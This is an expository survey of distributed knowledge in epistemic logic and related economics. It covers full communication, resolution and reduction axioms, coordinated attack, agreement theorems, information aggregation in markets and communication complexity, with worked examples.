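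Roelofsen (2005), in *Exploring Logical Perspectives on Distributed Information and its Dynamics*, defines a stricter test, called collective bisimulation, which applies the second and third conditions to every group of agents as well as to every individual. It also preserves statements about distributed knowledge. Roelofsen describes the comparison as a game in which one player, the spoiler, tries to show that two models differ and the other, the duplicator, tries to show that they don't. Starting from (0,0) and u, the spoiler chooses the group of a and b and moves from u to v. The duplicator must reply with a world that both agents consider possible at (0,0). The only such world is (0,0) itself, but p is true there and false at v, so the duplicator loses after one move. If the language has finitely many atoms, the duplicator can win games of every length exactly when the same statements,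 including those with D, are true at both starting worlds.

If two models are equivalent by this stricter test, they are still equivalent after the agents communicate. *Communication Pattern Logic* (2022) proves this for exchanges defined only by who informs whom, regardless of what information the agents have.

### When talking is enough

Van der Hoek and colleagues found that a model guarantees full communication if it is both finite and distinguishing. A model is distinguishing if, for any two worlds, some statement is true at one and false at the other. In a model that meets both conditions, every set of worlds has a description that fits only those worlds. If a leaves open some worlds that b has ruled out, b can therefore tell a exactly which ones to rule out. Once every other member has done this, a is left with only the worlds that no member has ruled out. Neither condition is enough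 alone. The two-bit model is finite, but no statement distinguishes (0,0) from (1,1), and full communication also fails in some distinguishing models with infinitely many worlds.

According to Roelofsen, the failures occur because an agent can rule out a world where everything the agent knows is true. At (0,0), everything agent a knows is also true at (1,0) and (1,1), but a rules out both because x is 0.

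This never happens in what Roelofsen calls a tight model, because each agent leaves open every world where everything the agent knows is true. For infinite models he adds a condition called saturation. If a set of statements is consistent with what an agent knows, the agent must leave open some world where all of them are true. Full communication holds in every model that is tight and saturated. One example is the canonical model for the basic language, where the links depend only on which statements an agent knows.

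A model can satisfy full communication without meeting these conditions. Roelofsen proves that a model satisfies full communication exactly when, for every group at every world, each basic statement consistent with what the members know is true in some world that they all consider possible.

To prove this, suppose the condition holds and φ does not follow from what the members know. Then ¬φ is consistent with their knowledge, so it is true in some world that they all leave open, and φ is not distributed knowledge. Now suppose the condition fails. Then some statement, such as ¬p at (0,0) in the two-bit model, is consistent with what the members know but false in every world they all leave open. Its negation is distributed knowledge but does not follow from what they know. The condition is exact largely because it nearly restates the principle, and tightness better explains what goes wrong.

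One can also keep every model and change the definition of D. In *Contraction Semantics for Distributed Knowledge*, Roelofsen and Wang (2005) propose merging all bisimilar worlds before taking the intersection. This turns the two-bit model into the model with only u and v, where the agents have distributed knowledge of neither p nor ¬p. For finite models, they prove that the new definition gives the same results in any two bisimilar models. They also prove that it satisfies a version of full communication in which members may also talk about common knowledge.

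The merged model, however, no longer records what the agents saw, such as which version of the contract each clerk has in hand. In a draft from the same year, *Bisimulation and Distributed Knowledge Revisited* (2005), Roelofsen himself called the idea "nothing but a technical trick" and said it had no intuitive motivation.

### Twelve definitions

Full communication says nothing about how the conversation proceeds. Galimullin and Kuijer therefore consider definitions of distributed knowledge that differ in four respects:

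- **What the members share:** statements of the basic language, or information in any form.
- **How much they share:** one statement each, or infinitely many. (One can join any finite number of statements with "and", so two or ten would add nothing.)
- **In what order they share it:** all at once, in an ordinary sequence, or in a sequence that can continue even after infinitely many steps.
- **Who has to learn the fact:** one member, or all of them.

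Not every combination makes sense. For example, one cannot count or order statements if the form of the information is unspecified. Galimullin and Kuijer prove that the twelve remaining combinations amount to only five different notions.

| What the members share | Who has to learn | Number of definitions |
|---|---|---|
| One statement each, at once or in turn | One or all | 4 |
| Infinitely many statements, at once or in an ordinary sequence | All | 2 |
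| Infinitely many statements, at once or in an ordinary sequence | One | 2 |
| Statements in a sequence that can continue after infinitely many steps | One or all | 2 |
| Information in any form | One or all | 2 |

The table lists the notions from strictest to most permissive, so anything that counts as distributed knowledge in one row also counts in every row below it. The top row is equivalent to full communication, and the bottom row is the intersection definition.

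The four definitions in the top row coincide because members can make conditional statements. Suppose Charlie says that Bob does not love Carol, while Alice, who knows that Bob loves Carol or Susan, says something trivial. Alice learns that Bob loves Susan, but Charlie doesn't. Charlie would have learned it too if Alice had instead said, at the same moment, "If Bob does not love Carol, he loves Susan," which she knows before Charlie speaks. In general, if a set of statements would let one member learn φ, that member already knows that φ is true if those statements are. By saying so, the member lets everyone else learn φ too.

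Speakers can also use conditionals instead of taking turns. Suppose a knows p, and b knows that p implies q. If a announces p first, b can then announce q. If they have to speak at the same time, a can say "p" while b says "if p, then q", and both still learn q.

The equivalence between distributed knowledge and full communication depends on compactness, which means that if φ follows from everything the members know, it follows from finitely many statements they know. Each member can then combine their share of those statements into one. Galimullin and Kuijer note that this argument would not work if the members could also talk about common knowledge, because that language is not compact.

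Despite these results, a discussion may still work better in practice than a single round of simultaneous statements, because the definitions require only that suitable statements exist. In a single round at a real meeting, Alice would have to pick the right conditional before hearing from Charlie, whereas taking turns would let her respond to what he said.

Conversation can fail to recover distributed knowledge when the members have infinitely much to say. Suppose a knows every entry in an infinite list of bits, b knows every entry in another, and the language has an atom for each entry. Both know that a statement r is true exactly when the lists are identical, and in fact every entry in both lists is 0. If each agent shares the whole list, both learn r. But one statement each is not enough, because a statement can mention only finitely many entries and the lists might differ in one that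 nobody has mentioned. This example also shows why van der Hoek and colleagues needed finite models for their guarantee, since full communication fails here even though any two worlds differ in some entry that the language can name.

In a variation on this example, conversation lets one agent learn r but not both. Whether r is true depends on whether the number of places where the lists differ is even or odd. Only b knows which of the two makes r true, and in this case it is an even number. After both agents have shared their lists, b sees that there are zero differences, which is an even number, and so learns r. But a does not learn r, because b's rule depends on infinitely many entries and no statement can express it. b cannot announce r either, because b does not know it until a has finished.

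If the conversation can continue after infinitely many steps, b can then announce r, so it no longer matters whether one agent or both must learn it. Such conversations can also establish facts that no member could learn otherwise. In Galimullin and Kuijer's example, a knows a collection of infinite lists, while b and c each have a private rule for deriving further facts from them. Because the language cannot express these rules, b and c have nothing to contribute until a has finished. They then need infinitely many more statements to report their results, which together settle the question.

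In a model with finitely many worlds, the first four rows of the table coincide, because any infinite set of statements rules out no more worlds than some finite subset of it does, and conditionals can turn that subset into one statement from each member. The intersection definition still differs, since in the two-bit model the agents have nothing useful to say, however long they talk.

### Information and talk

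The case for the intersection definition is that a group has whatever information its members have, however they might transfer it. If agent a has ruled out one world and agent b another, together they have ruled out both, even if no statement of epistemic logic describes either world. Galimullin and Kuijer suggest that the agents might use a richer language, point at the worlds, or merge their databases or neural networks. The intersection definition is still the usual one, and Balbiani and colleagues use it in their work on how groups resolve distributed knowledge.

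Van der Hoek and colleagues consider systems of agents that pass statements to one another, where one agent is supposed to become the "wise man" by collecting what the others know. In such a system, full communication determines whether that agent can succeed.

Roelofsen's draft suggests choosing between the definitions based on the language that the agents use among themselves. The intersection definition is right if they can tell one another about every distinction they can make, even when the logician's language cannot describe those distinctions. Full communication is right if they can say only what the logician's language can express. Galimullin and Kuijer (2024) also take no side when they present the taxonomy, saying that both definitions "can co-exist".

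The example of the clerks shows why both notions are useful. The intersection definition tests whether the two offices together had the information to tell that their contracts differed, and they did. Full communication, with the form as the language, tests whether head office could have learned this from the forms, and it could not. The results differ because the form has no box for the information that distinguishes the contracts. In a finite model, adding enough names to the language can always remove such a difference.

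People sometimes lack the words to share what they know. Two witnesses who each saw a stranger's face may be unable to describe it well enough to tell whether they saw the same man, though they could tell at once if each had a photograph.

Full communication is still a generous standard because it lets each member make a statement of any length and complexity. Galimullin and Kuijer mention tighter limits, such as five seconds of speaking time per member or a maximum complexity for each statement, but leave them out of their taxonomy.

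## Turning distributed knowledge into shared knowledge

Halpern and Moses view communication in a network as moving up the hierarchy of group knowledge. Fact discovery is enough if only one member needs to know the fact, but other tasks require fact publication. Their example of publication is a new communication convention in a computer network, which the processors can rely on only if they all know that the others are using it too.

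Deadlock detection requires only discovery. Suppose process 1 is waiting for a file that process 2 has locked, process 2 for one that process 3 has locked, and process 3 for one that process 1 has locked. As far as each can tell, the process it is waiting for is still working and will soon release the file.

One simple deadlock detection algorithm uses a message called a probe. Process 1 sends the probe to process 2, and any process that is itself waiting passes it on to the one it is waiting for. When the probe gets back to process 1, process 1 knows that the processes are waiting in a circle. Process 2 still doesn't know, because it cannot tell whether process 3 is waiting. Process 2 doesn't need to know, since process 1 can break the deadlock alone by giving up its file.

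The method works because a deadlock is what Halpern and Moses call a stable fact, one that stays true once it becomes true. If the processes could free themselves while the probe was travelling, the probe's information might be out of date by the time it returned.

### Sharing everything

A probe collects one particular fact. Ågotnes and Wáng's *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* models what happens when the members of a group share all their information with one another. This event is called resolution, and R_G φ means that φ is true after it. Resolution replaces each member's indistinguishability relation with the intersection of all the members' relations, and leaves everyone else's relation as it was:

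> R_G φ is true at s if and only if φ is true at s in the new model, where each member of G keeps only the links that every member of G had in the old one.

To evaluate D_G φ, we use the same intersection to select the worlds where we check φ and leave the model unchanged, whereas for R_G φ we use it to change the model and then check φ at the current world.

Balbiani and colleagues give the example of Anne, who knows p, and Bill, who knows that p implies q. Anne might know that a new recipe contains nuts, and Bill might know that if it does, the company must recall a batch. We can model this with four worlds. In every world, Anne can tell whether p is true, and Bill can tell whether "p implies q" is true. The implication is false only in world 2, where p is true and q is false.

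| World | p | q | Anne leaves open | Bill leaves open | Each leaves open after sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | 1, 2 | 1, 3, 4 | 1 |
| 2 | True | False | 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | False | True | 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| 4 | False | False | 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 3, 4 |

World 1 is the actual world. Anne cannot rule out world 2, and Bill cannot rule out world 4, so neither knows q. After they share what they know, each can rule out every world except world 1, so both know q. If the actual world were 3 or 4, they would not learn whether q is true by sharing, because their combined information would not settle it.

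Ågotnes and Wáng's reduction axioms translate statements about what will be true after sharing into statements about what is true before it. The main ones are:

- If p is a basic fact, R_G p holds exactly when p holds.
- If G and H have a member in common, R_G D_H φ holds exactly when D_{G∪H} R_G φ holds.
- If G and H have no member in common, R_G D_H φ holds exactly when D_H R_G φ holds.

Under the first axiom, talking about basic facts does not change them. In the second, anyone who belongs to both groups brings everything from G's meeting into H, so H can draw on the information of both groups. In the third, H gains none of G's information, but it knows that G has met and can take this into account. Two further axioms deal with "not" and "and".

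To find out whether Anne will know q, let G be Anne and Bill, and let H be Anne alone. The groups overlap, so the second axiom applies, followed by the first:

> R_{a,b} K_a q ⇔ D_{a,b} R_{a,b} q ⇔ D_{a,b} q

Anne will know q after sharing exactly if she and Bill have distributed knowledge of it beforehand. The same holds for Bill.

After resolution, all members have the same links, so following one member's links and then another's leads to no new worlds. Anything one of them knows is therefore common knowledge among them. Resolution both uncovers what the members jointly know and makes it common knowledge among them, which is a lot to expect of a real meeting. It also assumes that members can pass on every distinction they can make, so it sets aside the problem of full communication.

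Several small meetings are not always equivalent to one big one. If Anne and Bill share their information with each other, and Bill and Cath then do the same, Bill and Cath have everyone's information, but Anne has only her own and Bill's. If the two meetings happen in the opposite order, Cath doesn't get Anne's information.

Sometimes a few members are enough to discover a fact. In an example from *Comparing Knowledge*, a box contains a penny and a quarter. Alice knows which side of the penny is up, Bob knows which side of the quarter is up, and Charles knows whether the two coins match. Any two of them can combine what they know to work out both coins, but they still have to tell the third.

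### Facts that sharing makes false

Distributed knowledge of a statement does not guarantee that anyone will know it after the members share what they know. In world 1 of the table, q is true and Anne does not know it. This is the only world that Anne and Bill both leave open, so they have distributed knowledge that "q is true and Anne does not know q". But once they share, Anne knows q, which makes the statement false, so nobody can know it.

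Logicians call statements of this kind Moore sentences, after the philosopher G. E. Moore, who discussed how odd it is to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it." The reduction axioms show why sharing can never let Anne know her Moore sentence. She and Bill would need distributed knowledge beforehand that the sentence would still be true afterwards, which means distributed knowledge both of q and of the fact that they have no distributed knowledge of q. Distributed knowledge is always true, so they would both have and lack distributed knowledge of q, which is a contradiction.

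Ågotnes and Wáng state the exact condition for a statement to become common knowledge through sharing:

> R_G C_G φ ⇔ D_G R_G φ

For a group to make φ common knowledge by sharing internally, it must already have distributed knowledge that φ will be true after the sharing. If φ is an ordinary fact, meaning one that is not about what anybody knows, sharing does not change it, so this condition is the same as distributed knowledge of φ itself. *Learning What Others Know* (Baltag and Smets, 2020) points out that distributed knowledge of such a fact is both necessary and sufficient for the group to make it common knowledge in this way.

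The condition also covers statements that sharing makes true. "Anne knows q" is false in world 1, so it cannot be distributed knowledge there, but it becomes common knowledge between Anne and Bill once they share what they know.

Galimullin and Kuijer distinguish learning that a statement is true now from learning that it used to be true. Anne can learn the Moore sentence in the second sense. After talking to Bill, she can know that q was true a moment ago and that she did not know it then. The second sense fits distributed knowledge better, because distributed knowledge concerns the situation before anyone speaks. Galimullin and Kuijer also note that sharing as much as possible may not be the best strategy if the agents want to learn that a statement is still true.

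Most facts that organisations overlook, such as a faulty part or an unpaid bill, remain true when they are shared. The exceptions tend to involve secrecy or surprise. An inspector and a warehouse manager may have distributed knowledge that there will be an inspection tomorrow and that the manager doesn't know about it. If the inspector tells him, there will still be an inspection, but he will know about it.

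### What outsiders learn

Resolution leaves outsiders' links unchanged, but outsiders can still learn from it. In Ågotnes and Wáng's logic, everyone knows that the group is sharing its information, though outsiders do not know what the members tell one another. Whether the members consent to the sharing makes no difference to what people learn. Baltag and Smets point out that if a hacker reads someone's files and publicly brags about it, people end up knowing the same things as if the owner had openly granted access.

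Balbiani and colleagues use Cath to show what an outsider can learn. In their version of the story, all three people know from the start that Anne knows p and that Bill knows that p implies q. Taken literally, everyone would already know q, because anyone who knows that Anne knows p also knows p, and the same goes for what Bill knows. The example works if only Cath knows what the other two know. She then knows q herself, and the question is what she knows about Anne and Bill.

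In a synchronous logic, Cath notices that Anne and Bill have shared, so she knows that both of them now know q, and they know that she knows this. In an asynchronous logic, Anne and Bill may have shared without Cath noticing, and she still considers it possible that Anne does not know q. Suppose Anne then shares her information with Cath too. Cath now knows that Anne knows q, but Bill was not involved and does not know that Cath has found out.

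In the asynchronous logic, whether a statement is true depends on both the world and the history of who has shared with whom. Agents notice only the exchanges they take part in, so Cath cannot tell whether Anne and Bill have shared or nothing has happened. She knows a statement only if it is true in every combination of world and history that she considers possible.

Both reduction axioms for distributed knowledge then fail. For Cath, who is outside the group, the third axiom in the list would give:

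> R_{a,b} K_c K_a q ⇔ K_c R_{a,b} K_a q

The right-hand side is true because Cath knows that Anne would know q after sharing with Bill. The left-hand side is false because, after Anne and Bill share, Cath does not know that they have. A simpler law replaces the axiom: Cath's knowledge does not change when other people share without her.

The axiom for overlapping groups fails because people who attend one meeting may not know about the next. Suppose Anne, Bill and Cath have distributed knowledge that Anne will not know some fact r after she and Bill share what they know, because only David could tell her. The axiom implies that, after the meeting, Bill and Cath have distributed knowledge that Anne does not know r. But for all they know, she has since spoken to David.

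To rule this out, Bill and Cath would have to consider every series of exchanges that might have happened without them. There are infinitely many, so Balbiani and colleagues use a rule of proof with infinitely many premises. They leave open whether a finite set of axioms and rules would be enough.

When people share information asynchronously, they can all have the same information and still be unsure what the others know. In one example, four people hold three meetings, first without David, then without Anne and finally without Cath. Everyone then has everyone's information, but because Cath missed the last meeting, she does not know that Anne knows that David knows a fact p. She learns this only after another meeting with Anne and Bill. A single meeting of all four would have made it common knowledge that everyone had all the information.

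### Acting at the same time

One person who knows that a batch contains nuts may be able to order a recall alone. Other actions succeed only if several people act together, which can require common knowledge. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978.

Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy in the valley. They will win if they attack simultaneously, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. They have made no plan and can communicate only by a messenger, who normally needs an hour for the journey but may get lost or captured. Tonight he gets through every time. How long will it take the generals to coordinate an attack?

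They never can. As with the emails about a dinner date, whoever sends the last message does not know whether it has arrived. A short proof shows that no scheme can solve this. Suppose some scheme worked with k + 1 messages. The sender of the last one attacks without knowing whether it has arrived. Since the scheme guarantees that both generals attack if either does, the other must attack even if the last message gets lost. That message is therefore unnecessary, and k messages would be enough. Repeating the argument removes every message, but then B would not know about the plan.

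Common knowledge explains why. A general's decision depends only on what he has seen and heard, so if A attacks, he would also attack in every situation he cannot tell apart from the actual one. A correct scheme guarantees that B attacks in those situations too. A therefore knows that both are attacking, and by the same argument so does B. This holds in every possible situation where both attack, including those the generals cannot rule out, so each also knows that the other knows, and so on indefinitely. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) proves a similar result for any number of agents who must all fire at once after one of them receives a signal. They cannot fire until it is common knowledge that the signal has arrived.

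Under Halpern and Moses's theorem about unreliable messages, a fact can still become common knowledge if it would have done so without any messages. For example, if everyone can see the same clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. The theorem also holds if every message is sure to arrive eventually, with no limit on how long it takes.

Even a small uncertainty about timing can prevent a fact from becoming common knowledge. Suppose processor R2 sends a message to processor D2, and it is common knowledge that messages arrive either immediately or after exactly one second. R2 must wait a second to be sure that D2 has the message. D2 does not know when R2 sent it, so it must allow for an extra second before it can be sure that R2 knows this, and R2 must allow for D2's uncertainty in turn. Each further round of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another second.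 According to *Common knowledge revisited*, each agent must come to know infinitely many new facts for something to become common knowledge, and at this rate that would take forever.

A shared clock solves the problem. If R2 writes the sending time in the message, then one second later it is common knowledge that R2 has sent it. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) gives the example of two newspapers, the *New York Times* and *El País*, which have agreed with WikiLeaks to publish a secret simultaneously or not at all. At time t + 3 both editors know the secret, and by t + 7 each knows that the other knows it. They still have to wait until t + 10, when all the time limits for the messages have passed. Because the limits are common knowledge, the secret is then common knowledge, and both newspapers can publish.

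Halpern and Moses argue that, strictly speaking, no practical system can create new common knowledge, because there is always some uncertainty about timing. Even the muddy children may understand their father's announcement at slightly different moments. People and computers can still coordinate, they explain, because most tasks do not require perfect simultaneity. A broadcast that reaches everyone within a few seconds produces a state weaker than common knowledge, but sufficient for actions that can happen within a few seconds of one another. For many purposes, it is also safe to use a simplified model in which everyone hears a fact at once and it becomes common knowledge.

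When messages may fail to arrive, no scheme can guarantee that if one of the two generals attacks, the other will eventually attack too, even if they need not attack at the same time. But under suitable assumptions about how often the messenger gets through, a scheme can make the second attack very likely. Few organisations have or need the certainty that the impossibility result rules out.

These results also limit resolution. By definition, resolution gives the members common knowledge of every ordinary fact they had distributed knowledge of, so no exchange of unreliable messages can fully achieve it. Anne and Bill can still both learn q by email, which is enough for a recall but not for the generals' attack.

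### What a group knows how to do

People who know what is true may still not know what to do. Liu and Wang define distributed know-how by adding actions to the model. Some actions belong to a whole group, such as two people moving a heavy couch around a corner. A group can also use any action of its members or subgroups and combine independent actions by different people. The group has distributed know-how for a goal if it has some strategy, possibly with many steps, and distributed knowledge that the strategy will end and achieve the goal.

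Their example of two doctors shows how this depends on distributed knowledge of facts. Suppose a patient has a heart problem and a kidney problem. The first doctor knows about the heart problem but not whether there is a kidney problem, and the right treatment for the heart depends on this. The second doctor is in the opposite position, so neither knows which treatment to give. Together they have distributed knowledge that the patient has both problems, which settles both treatments, so they have distributed know-how for curing the patient.

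Each action in the strategy depends on which possibilities the group's combined information leaves open, so the doctors have to talk before they can follow it and treat the patient. Like distributed knowledge, distributed know-how describes what a group could do by pooling its information.

### Common knowledge between groups

Large organisations rarely bring everyone together in one meeting, and more often each office holds its own. Baltag and Smets ask when meetings within separate groups are enough to make a fact common knowledge among everyone. For an ordinary fact, the condition is that it is common distributed knowledge. This means that each group has distributed knowledge of the fact, each has distributed knowledge that every other group has distributed knowledge of it, and so on without end.

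One of their models has three worlds and four agents. Suppose a machine has a fault in its left, middle or right part. Anne and Cath can tell only whether it is in the right part, and Bill and David can tell only whether it is in the left part. Anne and Bill work in one office, Cath and David in another. The fault is in the middle, so nobody knows where it is. But Anne and Cath can rule out the right part, and Bill and David can rule out the left, so each office can locate the fault by pooling what its members know. If all four know what kind of information each of them has, and that both offices are meeting, the location becomes common knowledge among them without the offices exchanging messages.

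If Anne and Bill could not tell whether the other office's instruments were working, both offices might still find the fault, but Anne and Bill would not know that the other office had found it. The location would then be distributed knowledge in each office but not common distributed knowledge.

Baltag and Smets introduced the notion partly to solve a technical problem. Ågotnes and Wáng have no reduction axiom for common knowledge when the group that shares only partly overlaps with the group whose common knowledge is in question, and they use a special proof rule instead. Baltag and Smets argue that this rule is correct but too weak to prove every truth, and that the published completeness proof has a gap. They add common distributed knowledge to the language and obtain a reduction axiom that covers such cases. The axioms for distributed knowledge are unaffected. *Group Knowledge of Hypothetical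 Values* (2025) extends the approach to agents who know or exchange the values of variables, and again gives a complete set of axioms.

The order in which common and distributed knowledge are combined matters. In a card game from Shi's *Logic of (Common or Distributed) Knowledge*, Bob and Carter hold 25 cards each and share one more, which both can see. Alice holds the last card in the deck of 52. She looks at the shared card, and Bob and Carter each look at hers. Alice now knows only two cards. But Bob has seen every card except Carter's 25, so he can work out Carter's hand, and Carter can work out Bob's. The whole deal is common knowledge between Bob and Carter.

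Alice combines her own information with what Bob and Carter already had in common, and Shi calls what she then knows distributed common knowledge. Bob and Carter each first combine their own information with Alice's, so what they have in common afterwards is common distributed knowledge. Shi proves that in any exchange of this form, Bob and Carter end up with common knowledge of everything that Alice's new information implies about the cards.

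## Models of limited communication

In resolution, every member of a group shares everything they know. Most groups share much less. A forecaster reports a probability without all the evidence behind it, and a buyer sees a price but not the events that moved it. Economists and computer scientists have worked out how much of a group's distributed knowledge people can recover from such summaries, and how long messages must be when a summary is not enough.

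### Hayek's argument about prices

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that nobody has all the facts on which an economy depends. They exist only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces in the minds of many people. He mainly meant local and temporary facts, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are sailing half empty, rather than scientific knowledge. A planner cannot gather these facts as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in place or quality, and those differences may matter for a decision. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide, and he thought that this person could learn what he needs to know about the rest of the economy from prices.

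In Hayek's example, a source of tin fails, or someone finds a profitable new use for it. The price rises and users economise. Demand for substitutes grows, their prices rise too, and soon tens of thousands of people are adjusting in the right direction, though perhaps only a handful know the cause. This differs from Halpern and Moses's fact discovery because the tin users never find out what happened, and for their purposes they don't need to. But a manufacturer deciding whether to redesign a product might need to know whether a mine had closed for a month or for good, which today's price alone would not show.

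The economist Joseph Schumpeter had written that consumers, by valuing goods, automatically value the means of producing them, because one valuation implies the other. Hayek replied that this implication helps only someone who has all the relevant facts in mind at once. He argued that an economist who shows that the facts jointly determine an answer must still show how people with partial knowledge arrive at it. His own essay contains no model of how this happens through prices, and he conceded that the adjustments are probably never perfect. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, credits Sanford Grossman with a formal result in 1976, for a market where each trader is too small to affect the price and the errors in traders' information follow a particular statistical pattern.

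### Agreement without pooling

A conversation in which two people only state probabilities is simpler to analyse than a market. Suppose they have a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Aumann proved in 1976 that if they have common knowledge of the probability each assigns to an event, the two probabilities are equal. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that if the two people take turns stating their current probabilities, and there are finitely many possible worlds, they always end up agreeing (recalled in Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, *Rational Dialogues*, 2023).

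Each statement lets the listener rule out the worlds where the speaker would have said something else. There are finitely many worlds, so this must eventually stop. At that point, Alice would state the same probability in every world that an eavesdropper with no private information could not rule out, so her number is also the probability of the event across all those worlds. The same is true of Bob's number, and they started from the same prior, so the two numbers must be equal.

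Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis give a method for constructing such dialogues, and one of the smaller dialogues it produces can easily be restated as a medical example. Alice has seen a patient's scan and Bob has seen the blood test. Each test has three possible results, and both doctors know how many of 80 earlier patients with each combination had the disease.

| | Blood result 1 | Blood result 2 | Blood result 3 |
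|---|---|---|---|
| Scan result 1 | 9 of 12 | No patients | 0 of 24 |
| Scan result 2 | No patients | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Scan result 3 | 0 of 24 | 8 of 8 | No patients |

The new patient has result 1 on both tests. Alice says 1/4. Bob learns nothing from this, because a quarter of the patients in every row had the disease. Bob also says 1/4, since 9 of the 36 patients in his column had it. He would have been certain if he had seen either of the other blood results, so Alice now knows that he has result 1. She raises her estimate to 9/12, or 3/4. If she had seen scan result 3, she would have said 0, so Bob can work out her result and also raises his estimate to 3/4, the probability they would have reached by comparing results at the start.

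After one statement each, the doctors already agreed on 1/4 and might have stopped there, but such an agreement may not last if the discussion continues. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) uses the term "lasting agreement" only for the point where further statements could never change what anyone says.

A group can agree indefinitely and still leave some of its information unused. In the two-bit model, suppose that Alice and Bob get their bits from separate fair coin tosses, and each announces the probability that the bits match. Alice says 1/2 whichever bit she has, so Bob learns nothing about her bit. He says 1/2 for the same reason. They can repeat this forever, though if they pooled their bits, the probability would be 0 or 1.

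The failure depends on the coins being exactly fair. If Bob's coin shows 1 with probability 0.6, Alice gives the probability of a match as 0.6 when she has 1 and 0.4 when she has 0. Bob can then infer her bit and say for certain whether the coins match. With a probability of 0.501 this would still work in theory, but not if Alice rounds to the nearest per cent.

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, explain the difference in terms of how valuable each person's information is. If a forecast's error is its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 if the bits match and 0 if they don't, then a forecast of 1/2 always has an error of 1/4. Learning Alice's bit doesn't reduce the error for someone who knows neither bit, but it reduces the error from 1/4 to 0 for someone who already knows Bob's. Such information is complementary, because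 each piece makes the other more valuable. Two pieces are substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, as when two people have read overlapping reports. Frongillo and colleagues prove that if the information is substitutable, and remains so whatever part of it the conversation has revealed, then people who nearly agree are also close to the estimate they would reach by pooling everything.

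Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, prove a weaker guarantee that holds for every prior. When two rational people with a common prior agree, their forecast is at least about as accurate as the best weighted sum, with bounded weights, of the quantities they have observed. This guarantee may be quite good for an economic forecast built from many indicators, but it is useless for the matching bits, because no weighted sum of them beats a constant forecast of 1/2.

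### What a market price reveals

A price combines the opinions of many people into a single number. *Computation in a Distributed Information Market* (Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues, 2005) examines when traders can learn the answer to a yes-or-no question from the price of a security that pays $1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no. In the model, each of n traders has one bit, the bits together determine the answer, and all traders have a common prior. In each round, every trader bids what they expect the security to pay, the price is the average bid, and everyone updates their beliefs based on the price.

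Suppose two traders have fair, independent bits, and a security pays $1 if at least one bit is 1. Trader 1 has 0 and bids $0.50. Trader 2 has 1, knows that the security will pay, and bids $1. The price is $0.75. Two zeros would have produced a price of $0.50 and two ones a price of $1, so everyone can tell that exactly one bit is 1. Both traders bid $1 in the second round, and the price then equals the security's payout.

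If the security instead pays when the bits differ, both traders bid $0.50 whatever their bits are, and the price stays there. This function is called parity, and for two bits it is the opposite of testing whether they match.

Feigenbaum and colleagues prove that the price reaches the right answer under every common prior exactly when the security's payoff is a weighted threshold function of the bits. In such a function, each bit has a weight, and the security pays if the weights of the bits equal to 1 add up to at least 1. "At least one" is a weighted threshold with a weight of 1 for each bit, and a majority of three is one with weights of 1/2. For every other function, the price stays at $0.50 under some prior.

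Thresholds work because trading cannot settle at a price strictly between 0 and 1. If it did, all the traders would have the same expectation, equal to the price, so no trader's own bit would affect the probability that the security pays. Each bit would then be 1 equally often in the remaining worlds where the security pays and in those where it doesn't, and the average weighted total would be the same in both groups. But the total is at least 1 in every world where the security pays and less than 1 in every other, so the averages cannot be equal.

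No such weights exist for parity. If we draw the four pairs of bits as the corners of a square, the matching pairs lie on one diagonal and the differing pairs on the other. A weighted threshold would have to separate the diagonals with a straight line, which is impossible because they cross. Each bit averages 1/2 on both diagonals, so knowing one bit alone doesn't help identify which diagonal the pair is on.

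When the market works, the traders need at most n rounds, even though there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of bits, because each new price gives them one linear equation in the unknown bits. Some threshold securities require about n/2 rounds.

The organiser of a market could also solve the parity problem by opening a second market, in a security that pays if trader 1's bit is 1. Its price would reveal that bit, and trader 2 could then work out the answer. The original market, like the clerks' form, lacked a place to record one bit. However, it is hard to know in advance which securities to offer. Feigenbaum and colleagues note that covering every combination of bits generally requires a number of securities that grows exponentially with the number of bits.

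Their traders bid honestly and don't think about later rounds, whereas Ostrovsky's can plan ahead and mislead one another. In one of his two models, traders take turns revising a public forecast of a security's value, and an automated market maker later pays each trader according to how much their revisions improved the forecast. Whether the market works depends on whether the security is separable. A security is non-separable if, under some prior, every trader would expect the same value v in every possible world, though the security is worth something else in at least one of those worlds. Otherwise it is separable. The matching bits are non-separable, with v = 1/2. When each trader has one bit, the separable yes-or-no securities are exactly the weighted thresholds.

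Ostrovsky proves that the price of a separable security approaches its pooled value in every equilibrium, where no trader could gain by changing strategy alone. If the price stayed wrong, some trader would repeatedly have a chance to profit by correcting it, so a strategy of never doing so could not be part of an equilibrium. For every non-separable security, there is a prior and an equilibrium in which the price does not reach the pooled value.

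Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point out in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* that a small change in what the traders know can make a separable security non-separable. In their model, traders can buy extra information in every period. As its cost falls, nearly all securities come to aggregate information, whatever the traders knew initially. In the matching example, a trader who could cheaply buy even a weak hint about the other bit would no longer expect exactly 1/2.

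### The cost of finding out

Alice and Bob can't find out whether their bits match by exchanging probabilities or prices, but they can do it with two bits of communication if Alice tells Bob her bit and he tells her the answer. Other questions require a lot of communication whatever the members say. Communication complexity is the study of how many bits people must exchange to compute something from information divided between them. Frongillo and colleagues explain that it differs from research on agreement because it requires a correct answer and allows any method of reaching it.

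Suppose a hospital's pharmacy has a list of patients who take a certain drug, and the cardiology department has a list of patients with a heart defect that makes the drug dangerous. Both lists come from the same register of n patients. The departments already have distributed knowledge of whether anyone is on both lists, because the two lists together determine the answer. To find out, the pharmacy could go through the register and send cardiology a 1 for each patient on its list and a 0 for everyone else. Cardiology could then reply with a yes or no, for a total of n + 1 bits.

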